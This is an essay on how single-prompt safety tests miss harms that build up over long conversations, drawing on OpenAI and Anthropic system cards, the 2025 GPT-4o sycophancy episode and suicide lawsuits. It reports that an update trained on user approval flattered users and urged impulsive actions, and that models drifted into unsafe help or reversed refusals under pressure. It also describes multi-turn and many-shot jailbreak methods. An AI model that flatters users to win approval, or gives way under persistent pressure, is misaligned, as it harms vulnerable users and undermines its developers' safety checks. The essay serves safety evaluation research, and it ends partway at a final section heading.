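# Why single-prompt safety tests miss harms that build up over many exchanges, and influence operations

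## What a single-prompt safety test measures

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, test them for safety before release. In much of this testing, the tester sends the model one prompt, and a grader marks the reply as acceptable or not. This is a single-turn test, where a "turn" is one message in a conversation. A multi-turn test grades the model's behaviour over a whole conversation.

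Some harms are visible in a single reply, such as an explanation of how to make a nerve agent. Other harms take longer to develop. A model may refuse a request nine times and grant it on the tenth. A lonely user may come to depend on a chatbot over a winter, even if a grader would not mark down any of its replies. The organiser of a covert political campaign can run it using only requests that look like ordinary office work.

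### How the test works

A single-prompt safety test uses a bank of harmful and harmless prompts. For instance, the developer Anthropic (2026) tests how its Claude models handle elections with 600 single requests based on patterns in real use. In 300 of them, the user wants something the model should not provide, such as false information about how to vote. The other 300 are legitimate requests that the model should answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 (a system card is the safety document a developer publishes with a new model) describes a broader, general bank that covers 16 policy areas, including illegal drugs and disordered eating, in seven languages.

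Each prompt goes to the model on its own, and a grader decides whether the reply helped with the harm. The grader is often another language model because there are hundreds or thousands of replies to mark. Anthropic, for example, uses a second Claude model to grade its test of political even-handedness. Such graders make mistakes. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) built a small trial test about teenagers' mental health in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, and their model grader agreed exactly with an expert on 77% of 30 sampled items. Most of the disagreements arose where the expert had picked up an implied meaning.

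The test produces two rates. The harmless response rate is the share of harmful prompts to which the model's reply did not assist the harm. Opus 5 scored 96.34% on this through the API, the direct connection that software developers use. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that the model declined to answer, which was 0.09% for Opus 5. The two rates need to be read together, because a model that refused everything would have a perfect harmless response rate. On the election bank, Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, replied safely to every harmful request and refused 0.33% of the legitimate ones, or one in 300.

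Single-prompt tests appeal to developers because they need no human participants, require only one reply per prompt, and can be repeated by anyone who has the prompt bank. Every model also gets the same words, so a difference in score reflects a difference between models. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 compares six models this way, with harmless response rates between 95.86% and 97.71%. In a multi-turn test, the user's second message depends on the model's first reply, so two models soon face different conversations.

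Comparisons between companies are much less reliable. *SafetyPrompts* (2024), a review of open safety datasets, found that evaluation practice is "highly idiosyncratic" and relies on a small fraction of the available datasets. Two companies that both report a score of 97% may have used different prompts and graders.

Single-turn tests are nonetheless the most common kind. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks (standard tests published for other researchers to reuse) and found that 68% relied on isolated single-turn exchanges, 89% used a fixed dataset, and 79% reduced safety to a pass or fail. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), which introduces a multi-turn test for AI agents, also describes the benchmarking of individual responses as the most mature part of the field.

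A harmless response rate of 96% describes how a model responded to one bank of prompts, so it does not mean that 4% of what the model writes to the public is harmful. Yu and colleagues prefer to call it an "observed frequency" rather than a probability. Estimating harm in real use requires knowing, at least, how often people make each kind of request. They attempt this for an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, by multiplying the share of prompts it did not refuse on each topic by how common the topic is in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The model let through 2.2% of the self-harm prompts and 4.9% of the hateful or toxic ones, roughly a twofold gap. But self-harm comes up less often in real use, so weighting widens the gap to about sixfold, with one query in 90,000 for self-harm and one in 15,000 for hateful or toxic content.

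Results also depend on where the model is tested. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) points out that most benchmarks query models through the API with fixed templates, while the public uses chat products, and cites evidence that models flatter users and push back to different degrees in the two settings. Testing outside the product can also overstate how often users would encounter failures. Anthropic computes its rates without the live filters and later monitoring that it adds in its products, so some of the failures in the bank would not reach a real user.

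### Harms that no single reply contains

A grader can judge a single reply or a whole conversation from one transcript, but larger units require more than that. A researcher can follow a user over time and ask whether that person's beliefs, mood or habits have changed. A developer can review all the conversations under one account and notice that requests made on different days are related. The widest unit is a campaign, which may involve several accounts, several people and tools from other companies. Its results appear on social media or in newspapers, where the developer sees no more than anyone else.

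A single-turn test works at the level of the reply, and harms escape it by three routes.

One kind of failure is drift, where a model that behaves well early in a conversation gives an unsafe reply later. For example, a user asks for a diet of 600 calories a day, and the model advises against it and suggests seeing a doctor. The user then says that the doctor has agreed, that the diet went fine last year, and that a rough menu would do. Thirty messages into the conversation, the model writes the menu. Anyone who reads the whole conversation can identify the bad reply.

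In composition, a person combines replies that are each acceptable into something harmful. Say a man wants to track down a former partner who has moved away. He asks how public routes work on a running app, which cafés in a certain suburb open before seven, and how to word a friendly note asking a florist to confirm a delivery address. No sensible grader would fail any of those answers. Testers at Anthropic found something similar in cybersecurity conversations, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 often helped step by step until a clearly harmful step appeared. In surveillance tests, the newer Sonnet 5 drew up a taxonomy for profiling people and then declined to apply it to social media posts. That was the right place to stop, but the user still had the taxonomy.

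A cumulative effect is a change in a user's beliefs, mood or habits that comes from repeated use rather than any single reply. For example, a woman tells a chatbot about every quarrel with her sister and gets a warm, reasonable answer each time. After four months, she has stopped ringing her sister. Every reply may be acceptable, so a tester who wants to detect the change has to measure the woman's beliefs, mood or habits.

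### Forty replies at 1% each

Part of the trouble with long conversations is plain arithmetic. Suppose that each reply has a 1% chance of failing and that each failure is independent of the others. One reply is then fine with probability 0.99, and forty in a row are fine with probability 0.99 multiplied by itself forty times, about 0.67. The chance of at least one failure in a conversation of forty turns (counting the model's replies) is what remains:

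$$1 - 0.99^{40} \approx 0.33$$

If a model has an independent 1% chance of failing on each reply, it will fail at least once in about a third of 40-reply conversations, even though it gets no worse as they go on.

This calculation is useful as a warning but is a poor forecast, partly because the failure rate comes from a set of harmful prompts, and most conversations contain none. Opus 5's rate of 3.66% gives about a 77% chance of at least one failure, but only for someone who sends forty harmful requests in a row.

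Independence is the weaker assumption, because failures may cluster in some conversations or become more likely as a conversation gets longer. If 1% of conversations go wrong in every reply and the other 99% in none, the average failure rate per reply is still 1%, but only 1% of conversations contain a failure. If instead the rate starts at 1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each reply, reaching 4.9% at the fortieth, about 70% of conversations contain a failure. A single-turn test samples only first replies, so it would return 1% in both cases. Yu and colleagues make the general point by comparison with safety engineering, where a risk estimate has to include the dependencies among failures, which safety benchmarks mostly leave out.

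There is some evidence that unsafe replies become more common as a conversation goes on, at least when the user keeps pushing. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested three open-weight models, which anyone can download, by having a second copy of each play a user who kept pressing a harmful request. One request concerned specialised medical advice and the other weapons. A safety classifier rated every reply. It rated 85% to 100% of first replies safe, depending on the model and the request. By the sixth reply the range was 38% to 61%, and by the fifty-first it was 15% to 44%.

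A constant failure rate cannot produce that decline. Meanwhile, the classifier rated the simulated user's own messages as increasingly safe, which suggests that the replies depended on the conversation's history as well as the latest message. Salmani and Lewis caution that a mild message can still pursue a harmful aim, that a different classifier might give different ratings, and that their design does not separate the effect of conversation length from the effects of repetition or the model's own earlier concessions. With two requests and three models, the experiment is a proof of concept and does not estimate how often ordinary users would encounter the problem.

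First-reply scores are some guide to how models compare in conversations. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) scored the same models on single prompts and on conversations, and found a rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean an identical order. A buyer choosing between models would still want both rankings, since GLM-4-32B ranked sixth on single prompts and first on conversations, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from third to eighth.

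The arithmetic does not help with composition. If every reply is acceptable, the failure rate is zero, and $1 - 1^{40}$ is also zero. The man looking for his former partner gets everything he needs from a conversation in which every reply passes. A longer test does not fix this if the grader still marks one reply at a time. The same is true of cumulative effect.

### The user that testers had in mind

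In *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems*, Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024) drew on earlier reviews, including *SafetyPrompts*, and reported that most existing safety evaluations graded individual replies to prompts written by researchers. Evaluations that ran over several turns or involved human participants often took the form of red teaming, in which testers play the attacker, and so assumed a user who meant harm.

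That assumption leaves out most of the people a cumulative effect would reach. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a student who talks to an AI companion every day for months. Each reply passes a standard safety check, but the student's decisions and emotional attachments gradually shift. They propose measuring the effect on people directly. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) similarly argues that testing isolated replies cannot show a user's mental health worsening from one stage of a conversation to the next.

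Ibrahim and colleagues were summarising other people's reviews and gave no count of their own. Two years later, Yu and colleagues found that 68% of benchmarks used the plain single-turn form, which is consistent with the earlier finding but means that about a third did not. Not all tests assume a malicious user any more, either. In *DailySafe* (2026), a multi-turn test of everyday assistance with text and images, the user pursues the same innocent task throughout, and the danger comes from facts that emerge along the way. The paper compares it with related tests, including one that starts from harmful requests and another that mixes harmful and benign intentions.

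### Influence operations and the Breakout Scale

Composition matters most when someone deliberately exploits it, and influence operations are the main political example. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* defines them as efforts to influence public or political debate and decision-making that rely at least partly on covert activity. The covert part is usually who is behind the effort. Thirty short comments from parents who oppose a school closure could be material for a novel, a classroom exercise or a fake grassroots movement. The text would be the same in each case, and the deception begins when someone posts the comments under thirty invented names.

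Measuring what such an operation achieves is hard even for full-time researchers. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran fake social media accounts, secretly called two opposing rallies at the same place in Houston, Texas. In *The Breakout Scale*, Nimmo (2020) recalls that he first considered this a success but later doubted it. Fewer than a dozen people attended one rally and an estimated 60 attended the other, nobody was hurt, and no outsider knew what the organisers had wanted. Changes in opinion are even harder to observe while an operation is running. Nimmo therefore proposed tracking how far the content visibly spreads from where the operators planted it.

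| Category | How far the operation has spread | Nimmo's example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | A Polish Twitter operation of 2017: 15,000 tweets within minutes, none a couple of hours later |
| Two | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms with no spread beyond the starting point | "Spamouflage Dragon", a pro-Chinese-government network whose posts drew reactions only from its own accounts |
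| Three | Several communities across several platforms | The "Pizzagate" and "QAnon" conspiracy theories before the press reported on them |
| Four | Mainstream media | A false story about Qatar's World Cup preparations that Reuters briefly reported |
| Five | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent figures | WikiLeaks offering to host emails that Russian military intelligence stole from the US Democratic Party |
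| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | The resignation of the party's chair after the release of those emails |

An operation can move up the scale and back down. The stolen emails appear in two rows of the table, and Nimmo judged that the Internet Research Agency had dropped from the top of the scale in late 2016 to limited spread on a single platform by October 2019. The categories describe only potential impact, since a politician may repeat an operation's message in a debate without persuading anyone.

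*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits operations that aim to go viral but fits badly when wide exposure was never the goal, such as when fake personas join a community and build relationships there. A Category One rating can mean that an operation failed, or that it reached the few dozen people its organisers were targeting.

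## ChatGPT in 2025: a flattering update and weaker safeguards in long conversations

In 2025, OpenAI published accounts of two failures in ChatGPT. In April it released an update that caused ChatGPT to flatter users, then withdrew it within days. In August the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued the company, and OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations.

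### The April update

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Late on Sunday the company tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a product's operator gives the model before the user's first message. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a statement from that week, OpenAI said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

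The fault came from training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes give a reply a thumbs-up because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes that this signal, together with changes to memory and fresher data, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company called this an early assessment and offered no experiment that separates the changes' effects.

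The update got through every check that could have stopped it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by a malicious user, and a flattering model is no special help to an attacker. Results on OpenAI's fixed test sets, which cover things like maths, coding and personality, generally looked good. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. But the A/B test relied on thumbs-up rates, side-by-side preferences and usage, which rewarded much the same thing as the new training signal, so a model that had learned to win approval would be expected to pass.

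The only warning came from some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model before launch. They reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the good numbers than to the testers' unease, and later described this as the wrong call. It had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. It was also researching emotional reliance, including in a trial with the MIT Media Lab, but had not made that work part of its launch process.

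A single-turn test could have caught much of this flattery. A tester could send the model a hopeless business plan or a furious resignation letter and check whether the reply raises any objection. So the April update is better evidence that OpenAI had left flattery out of its tests than that single-prompt tests cannot detect it.

The format matters more for flattery's effects on people over time. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI admitted that it "did not fully account for how users’ interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time". A thumbs-up records how someone felt about one reply, so it would miss a cumulative effect. OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly. A test that starts each conversation without memory of earlier ones would miss that. But the update was live for only a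 few days, so the episode provides little evidence about lasting effects.

OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also committed to blocking a launch over behaviour or personality problems, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement and the A/B results look good.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine died by suicide at 16 in April 2025, after extensive conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matt and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August (Edwards, 2025, *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*). They allege that ChatGPT discouraged their son from turning to his family, and that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content but did not intervene.

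OpenAI disputes that it is responsible. It said ChatGPT had encouraged the teenager to seek help, according to Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release*. In its November 2025 court filing, the company said ChatGPT had done so more than 100 times, and argued that the teenager had broken the terms of use by getting around its safety measures.

The two accounts could both be true, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline a hundred times and still give a harmful answer on another occasion. A tester who graded only the first reply to a first mention of suicide might well have passed the model. Whether OpenAI is legally liable is a separate question that depends partly on causation and what the company knew.

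OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on 26 August, discussed ChatGPT in general and referred to "recent heartbreaking cases" without naming the Raines. It said that the company's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that, as a conversation grows, "parts of the model’s safety training may degrade". Its example of this drift was a user who mentions suicidal intent and is correctly pointed to a hotline, but who might, after many messages over a long period, get an answer that breaks the rules. OpenAI also conceded that the filters meant to block dangerous replies had sometimes underestimated how serious the content was.

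OpenAI did not concede that this had happened to Adam Raine, and it gave no figure for how often it happens. A week later, the company announced that it would start routing some sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before replying. OpenAI's reason was that these models apply safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).

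### Why safeguards might weaken

OpenAI's explanation is that safety training degrades as the exchange grows, which mostly restates the problem. The cause may be that most of the model's safety training consists of short exchanges, with few examples resembling the fortieth message of a distressed conversation. This fits OpenAI's remark that the safeguards do best in "common, short exchanges", but the company has not published how long its training conversations are, so this is a guess.

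There is better evidence that a model's earlier replies affect its later ones. A language model writes each reply as a continuation of everything before it, including its own mistakes, so a small concession in one reply becomes part of the text it continues in the next. In 2024, Anthropic researchers filled prompts with invented exchanges in which an assistant answered harmful questions. The more exchanges a prompt contained, the more likely models were to answer the next harmful question. This shows that the mechanism exists, but not how much everyday drift it explains, because ordinary conversations do not contain hundreds of bad examples. OpenAI seems to take the mechanism seriously. In its November 2025 safety card for GPT-5.1, it described its tests as typically very long conversations "seeded" with bad replies from past models.

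Sometimes the model may have failed to connect two things the user said, even though its standards haven't slipped. For example, a question about how long a building's roof stays unlocked is alarming if the user wrote an hour earlier that they did not want to live, though it would be ordinary from a maintenance worker. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training aimed at this problem. In tests with long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases where the danger was to other people.

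Those gains suggest that missed connections are part of the problem, though OpenAI gave no starting rates. If the 50% gain is relative, it could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

A user's persistence may also matter, but the experiment by Salmani and Lewis could not separate its effect from that of conversation length or the model's earlier concessions. A researcher could separate them by ending several conversations of equal length with the same dangerous request. One conversation would be filled with small talk, another with repeated requests, and a third with earlier concessions by the model.

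The best remedy depends on why safeguards weaken in long conversations. More training on long conversations might help if the model has had too little practice with them, but if it is copying its own earlier mistakes, having the product start a fresh conversation might work better.

### How many users, and how reliable

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, estimated how many users show signs of crisis and reported test scores for an updated version of GPT-5, by then ChatGPT's default model. The last two columns of the table give those scores, which are the share of replies that an automated grader judged acceptable on more than 1,000 difficult conversations per row.

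| Sign in the conversation | Weekly users | Messages | August GPT-5 | October GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 27% | 92% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 77% | 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 50% | 97% |

Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reported more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is at least 1.2 million people. The rows overlap, since one person can show several signs. They also do not measure harm caused by ChatGPT, because many people in distress would have been in distress anyway.

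OpenAI made these estimates by writing detailed definitions of each sign and looking for matches in real traffic. Rare conditions are hard to count this way. In a hypothetical case where 0.05% of users are in crisis, a detector might catch 90% of them but also wrongly flag one in a thousand of everyone else. It would then flag about 0.145% of users, nearly three times the true share, and roughly two-thirds of those flagged would be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledged that it has to tolerate some false positives to find enough real cases, and warned that its estimates might change materially.

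The test scores may exaggerate the improvement, because OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to produce bad replies. If it chose ones that the August model handled badly, that model's 27% is low partly because of the selection, and almost any replacement would look much better. The change in real traffic is more informative. OpenAI estimated that undesirable replies in real traffic fell by 65% for the first two rows and about 80% for emotional attachment. Clinicians who compared the October model with GPT-4o found between 39% and 52% fewer undesired replies, although they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

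OpenAI reported that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" on a new set of hard, long conversations, which it based on real-world scenarios and again chose because failure was likely. The chart for this result covers requests for self-harm instructions. OpenAI did not say how many conversations it tested, how long they were, or whether 95% is a share of replies or of whole conversations. If 95% of conversations contain no failure, one in twenty goes wrong. If 95% of replies are safe and failures are independent, about 87% of 40-reply conversations would contain at least one failure. The figure is good evidence of progress on OpenAI's own test, but parents cannot use it to estimate how likely ChatGPT is to fail their child.

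### What OpenAI tests over many turns now

In OpenAI's 2025 tests, the model read a conversation written in advance and a grader marked its final reply, so the tests could not show how the model's own earlier replies would have changed the conversation. Before launching GPT-5.3 Instant in early 2026, the company added tests with a simulated user, a language model that plays a person in difficulty and responds to whatever the tested model writes. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), these tests cover mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, and a grader checks every reply.

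OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) reports the share of the model's messages that followed OpenAI's policy, which was 99.9% for mental health, 96.3% for emotional reliance and 91.3% for self-harm. GPT-5.1 Instant had scored 84.2% for self-harm. But these scores don't show how many conversations included a failure. If each self-harm conversation had ten messages from the model, the 8.7% of messages that failed could all be in 8.7% of the conversations, or they could be spread one per conversation over 87% of them. OpenAI has the transcripts, so it could also publish the share of conversations with at least one failure.

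Even if the numbers are accurate, the tests may measure the wrong thing. The blogger thezvi complains in *GPT 5.5* that they check only whether the model violated a policy, when the important question is whether the reply helped or harmed the user. A model that reads out a helpline number and changes the subject would pass these tests but might not help the user.

For the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI also tried a test based on real conversations. It took conversations that people had held with GPT-5.2, removed identifying details, and had the new model rewrite the last reply. This avoids the unrepresentative prompts of a hand-picked test and includes the history that a single-turn test lacks. But GPT-5.2 wrote the earlier replies. If the new model would have encouraged a delusion from the third message on, the test will not show it, because the new model writes only the last reply.

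By September 2026, OpenAI was testing for danger spread across messages. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes sets of test conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent. OpenAI runs these tests with and without "safety context", which draws on notes about earlier conversations. A separate model writes the notes in rare, high-risk cases, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. The company reported significant gains on all of these sets.

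The Astra card also covers attackers who adjust their approach over several turns to get harmful help. OpenAI scores these tests strictly, so if an attacker gets ten attempts, the model passes only if it resists all ten. Applying that rule to conversations with vulnerable users would show how often the model responds safely throughout a conversation, which a share of messages doesn't show.

The simulated-user tests have become routine. In the same card's September appendix on the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI reported no statistically significant change from their predecessors on these tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update, lists the simulated-user tests again beside a separate test, MentalHealthBench.

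### The lawsuits and California's law

The Raine case was an early one among many lawsuits. In June 2026 a Canadian mother sued OpenAI over her daughter's suicide, and Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* described the litigation as mounting. In one week that October, eight state attorneys general and five sets of private plaintiffs filed complaints against OpenAI, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states filed separately but coordinated their suits, which share lawyers and long identical passages. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three suits that week, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

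Some newer complaints describe a gradual process. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reported in November on a complaint alleging that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband before helping her plan to kill him. These are allegations, and lawsuits are a poor guide to how often such harm occurs, because harmless conversations don't lead to lawsuits.

California passed a law on companion chatbots, SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many interactions, and exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service. An operator must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could be misled. It may not offer a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users at risk to crisis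 services, and the operator must publish it.

If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours of continuous use that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

The three-hour reminder is the part of SB 243 that deals most directly with long conversations. The law does not require operators to test whether their safeguards hold up over many turns. From July 2027, operators must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to crisis services. If a chatbot gave a user a hotline number on the first evening and harmful advice on the fortieth, the count would include only the referral.

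## Claude's scores on single prompts and on whole conversations

OpenAI publishes the share of acceptable messages in its simulated conversations, while Anthropic publishes the share of acceptable conversations. Anthropic's 2026 system cards also give the same model's single-prompt score on the same subject, and the two scores can differ widely. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 replied harmlessly to 99.28% of single prompts that suggested a risk of suicide or self-harm, but behaved appropriately in only 69% of test conversations on the subject.

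### How Anthropic tests a conversation

Each test begins with a specification, written by Anthropic's policy experts, of a user's persona, goal and tactics. For example, it might describe a student who has stopped sleeping, wants the chatbot to agree that her friends would be better off without her, and changes the subject whenever the chatbot mentions a helpline.

A Claude model then plays the user, as in OpenAI's simulated-user tests, and can keep pushing if the model under test wavers. A Claude model also grades the whole conversation against a rubric, a list of criteria for that area of risk. The appropriate response rate is the share of conversations in which the model behaved acceptably throughout. Each area has its own rubric, so Anthropic warns against comparing scores between areas. Its policy experts also read the transcripts and describe what went wrong.

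Anthropic runs the tests in two settings. In one, the model has no system prompt, as when a developer uses it through the API without adding instructions. In the other, it has a near-final version of the system prompt for claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The table combines results from Anthropic's cards for Opus 4.8 (May), Opus 5 (July) and Fable 5.1 (September), which was then Anthropic's most capable model. The figures in brackets are margins of error in percentage points.

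| Model and setting | Self-harm, single prompts | Self-harm, conversations | Child safety, single prompts | Child safety, conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, no system prompt | 99.05% | 58% (± 14) | 99.90% | 91% (± 4) |
| Opus 4.8, claude.ai | 99.94% | 78% (± 12) | 99.99% | 95% (± 4) |
| Opus 5, no system prompt | 99.28% | 69% (± 9) | 100% | 86% (± 4) |
| Opus 5, claude.ai | 100% | 90% (± 9) | 100% | 99% (± 2) |
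| Fable 5.1, no system prompt | 99.30% | 60% (± 14) | 99.90% | 84% (± 6) |
| Fable 5.1, claude.ai | 100% | 94% (± 7) | 99.98% | 100% |

Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, but the older models are still in service. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most queries flagged by the new model's cybersecurity filters go to Opus 4.8, and those flagged by its biology filters go to Opus 5.

Claude's single-prompt scores are already near the maximum. *protecting well being of users*, an unofficial summary of an Anthropic post, reports that two 2025 models, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, scored 98.6% and 98.7% on requests involving clear risk. Anthropic also built a harder set of single prompts, then retired it because recent models scored at or near the maximum on that too.

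A high score on single prompts didn't guarantee a high score on conversations. Among the five models in the July card, Mythos 5 had the best single-prompt score on self-harm without a system prompt (99.67%) and the worst conversation score (54%). The margins of error are wide enough that this ordering may be due to chance.

### What goes wrong in the conversations

Some failures are clear cases of drift. In one test, an adult asked Opus 4.8 about setting up encrypted messaging with a minor, and the model cautioned against hiding the messages from her parents. The user then claimed to be her parent. According to Anthropic, the model accepted the new identity without reconciling it with the earlier messages, and explained how to change the parental controls used for monitoring. Anthropic notes that this information is easy to find, so it would have been little help to an abuser. But a single-turn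 test would have missed the mistake, because a parent asking about parental controls is an ordinary request.

In a few conversations about influence operations, Opus 4.8 correctly refused and then reversed its refusal under pressure, often describing its earlier caution as excessive. Anthropic's reviewers found that Fable 5.1 sometimes loosened a limit it had already set, and sometimes helped before establishing what the user intended. They did not find these patterns pervasive.

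Other mistakes come early in a conversation and only look like mistakes once the user has written more. When a simulated user asked Opus 5 to research how abusers groom children, the model assumed good intent and gave a detailed account framed as prevention, then refused later when the user's intent became clearer. Anthropic also found that Opus 5's failures in several areas clustered in requests that the user presented as fiction, role-play or a mock-up.

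The problems in the self-harm conversations were often subtler. Opus 5 tended to give long, roundabout replies, which could overwhelm someone in crisis. It also speculated about diagnoses and sometimes validated a user's fears about seeking help. Fable 5.1 sometimes acknowledged that self-harm can bring relief, but those replies always discouraged self-harm and directed the user to human support. A grader asked only whether a reply facilitated self-harm could reasonably pass all of these replies.

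The models also resist a good deal of pressure. One simulated user asked Opus 4.8 for software that would infer people's religion and ideology from their social media activity, first saying it was for threat assessment and then for "market segmentation". The model refused, replying that relabeling the same software didn't make it a new request.

### What the system prompt changes

With the claude.ai system prompt, Opus 5's failure rate fell from 31% to 10% on self-harm conversations and from 14% to 1% on child safety. Some of this drop may be because Opus 5 always reasons before it replies on claude.ai, which Anthropic calls "thinking", while the API scores combine runs with thinking on and off. Fable 5.1 is a cleaner comparison because it always uses thinking in both settings, and its self-harm score rose from 60% to 94%.

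The prompt probably works so well because Anthropic wrote it to address failures the company had already found. Before launching Opus 5, Anthropic added instructions to avoid naming methods of suicide or self-harm, to keep replies concise where appropriate, and to make clear that Claude cannot diagnose mental health conditions. For Fable 5.1, it added language steering the model away from describing self-harm as effective, even when the user says it is.

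A system prompt may also counter drift, because the model rereads the original rules before every reply, however many concessions have built up in the conversation. It may also help that the prompt shows where the model is being used. An API request about self-harm with no system prompt could come from a novelist or a hospital's software team, while a message on claude.ai comes from a member of the public.

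The gains may be somewhat overstated, since Anthropic adjusted the prompt after seeing how the model failed and then reported scores on the same kind of test. The prompt may help less in conversations unlike the ones Anthropic simulated.

A system prompt doesn't help everywhere, either. In Anthropic's May card, the older Sonnet 4.6 did worse on child-safety conversations with the claude.ai system prompt (84%) than without it (95%). Opus 5 scored 91% on election conversations in both settings. The system prompt increases over-refusal only slightly, at least on self-harm, where Opus 5 declined 0.45% of harmless single prompts on claude.ai and 0.09% without the system prompt.

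This matters most to companies that build their own products on Claude. A companion app or homework helper built through the API does not get the claude.ai prompt, though Anthropic publishes it and developers can copy the relevant parts. Anthropic encourages developers to add comparable safeguards where users may be in distress, or where minors or bad actors may be present. It requires additional safeguards from business customers that serve minors.

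The bare model's score does not predict how such an app would behave. Anthropic's live filters would catch some failures, but a system prompt that tells the model to be a devoted girlfriend who never wants the user to leave could easily make its behavior worse. To find out, the developer has to test the finished product, including its system prompt, with simulated users.

### Is the gap as large as it looks?

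The single-prompt score of 99.28% and the conversation score of 69% measure different things. The conversation score is lower partly because each conversation gives Claude repeated chances to lapse, and one lapse fails the whole conversation.

The extra chances to fail in a longer conversation explain only a fairly small part of the gap here. If each of Opus 5's replies had an independent 0.72% chance of failing, it would get through 93% of ten-reply conversations without a failure. That figure would fall to 69% only if conversations ran to about 51 replies. On child safety, Opus 5 passed all the single-prompt tests, so the same calculation predicts a perfect score on conversations of any length, but it scored 86%.

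The remaining gap could come from drift, harder requests or stricter marking, and probably comes from all three. In a whole conversation, a simulated user can push back on Claude's replies. Graders may also require more than harmlessness. *Section 8*, a set of outside notes on the card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the self-harm graders checked for referral to crisis services and for concerns about the role an AI should play. A kind, harmless reply that didn't mention a helpline might pass the single-prompt test and fail the whole-conversation test.

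Mythos Preview's score depended heavily on the testers' choices. According to *Section 8*, it behaved appropriately in 94% of self-harm conversations when Anthropic first tested it. For the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic switched from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.6 both to play the user and to grade the conversations, and recalibrated a small number of rubrics. The new simulated user was more persuasive and the new grader slightly stricter, and Mythos Preview's score fell to 54%.

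Scores from different versions of the test are therefore not comparable, and the 69% score does not measure the share of real conversations about self-harm that Opus 5 handles well. Comparisons within one card are more reliable, because Anthropic publishes updated scores for the older models too.

Anthropic could find out how much of the gap is drift from the transcripts it already has. It could take the user message just before each failure, send it to the model on its own, and grade the reply against the same criteria. If the model handled the message well, the earlier conversation probably caused the failure. If it failed again, the single-prompt bank was missing some hard prompts. Anthropic would have to leave out messages that make no sense out of context.

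### About fifty conversations

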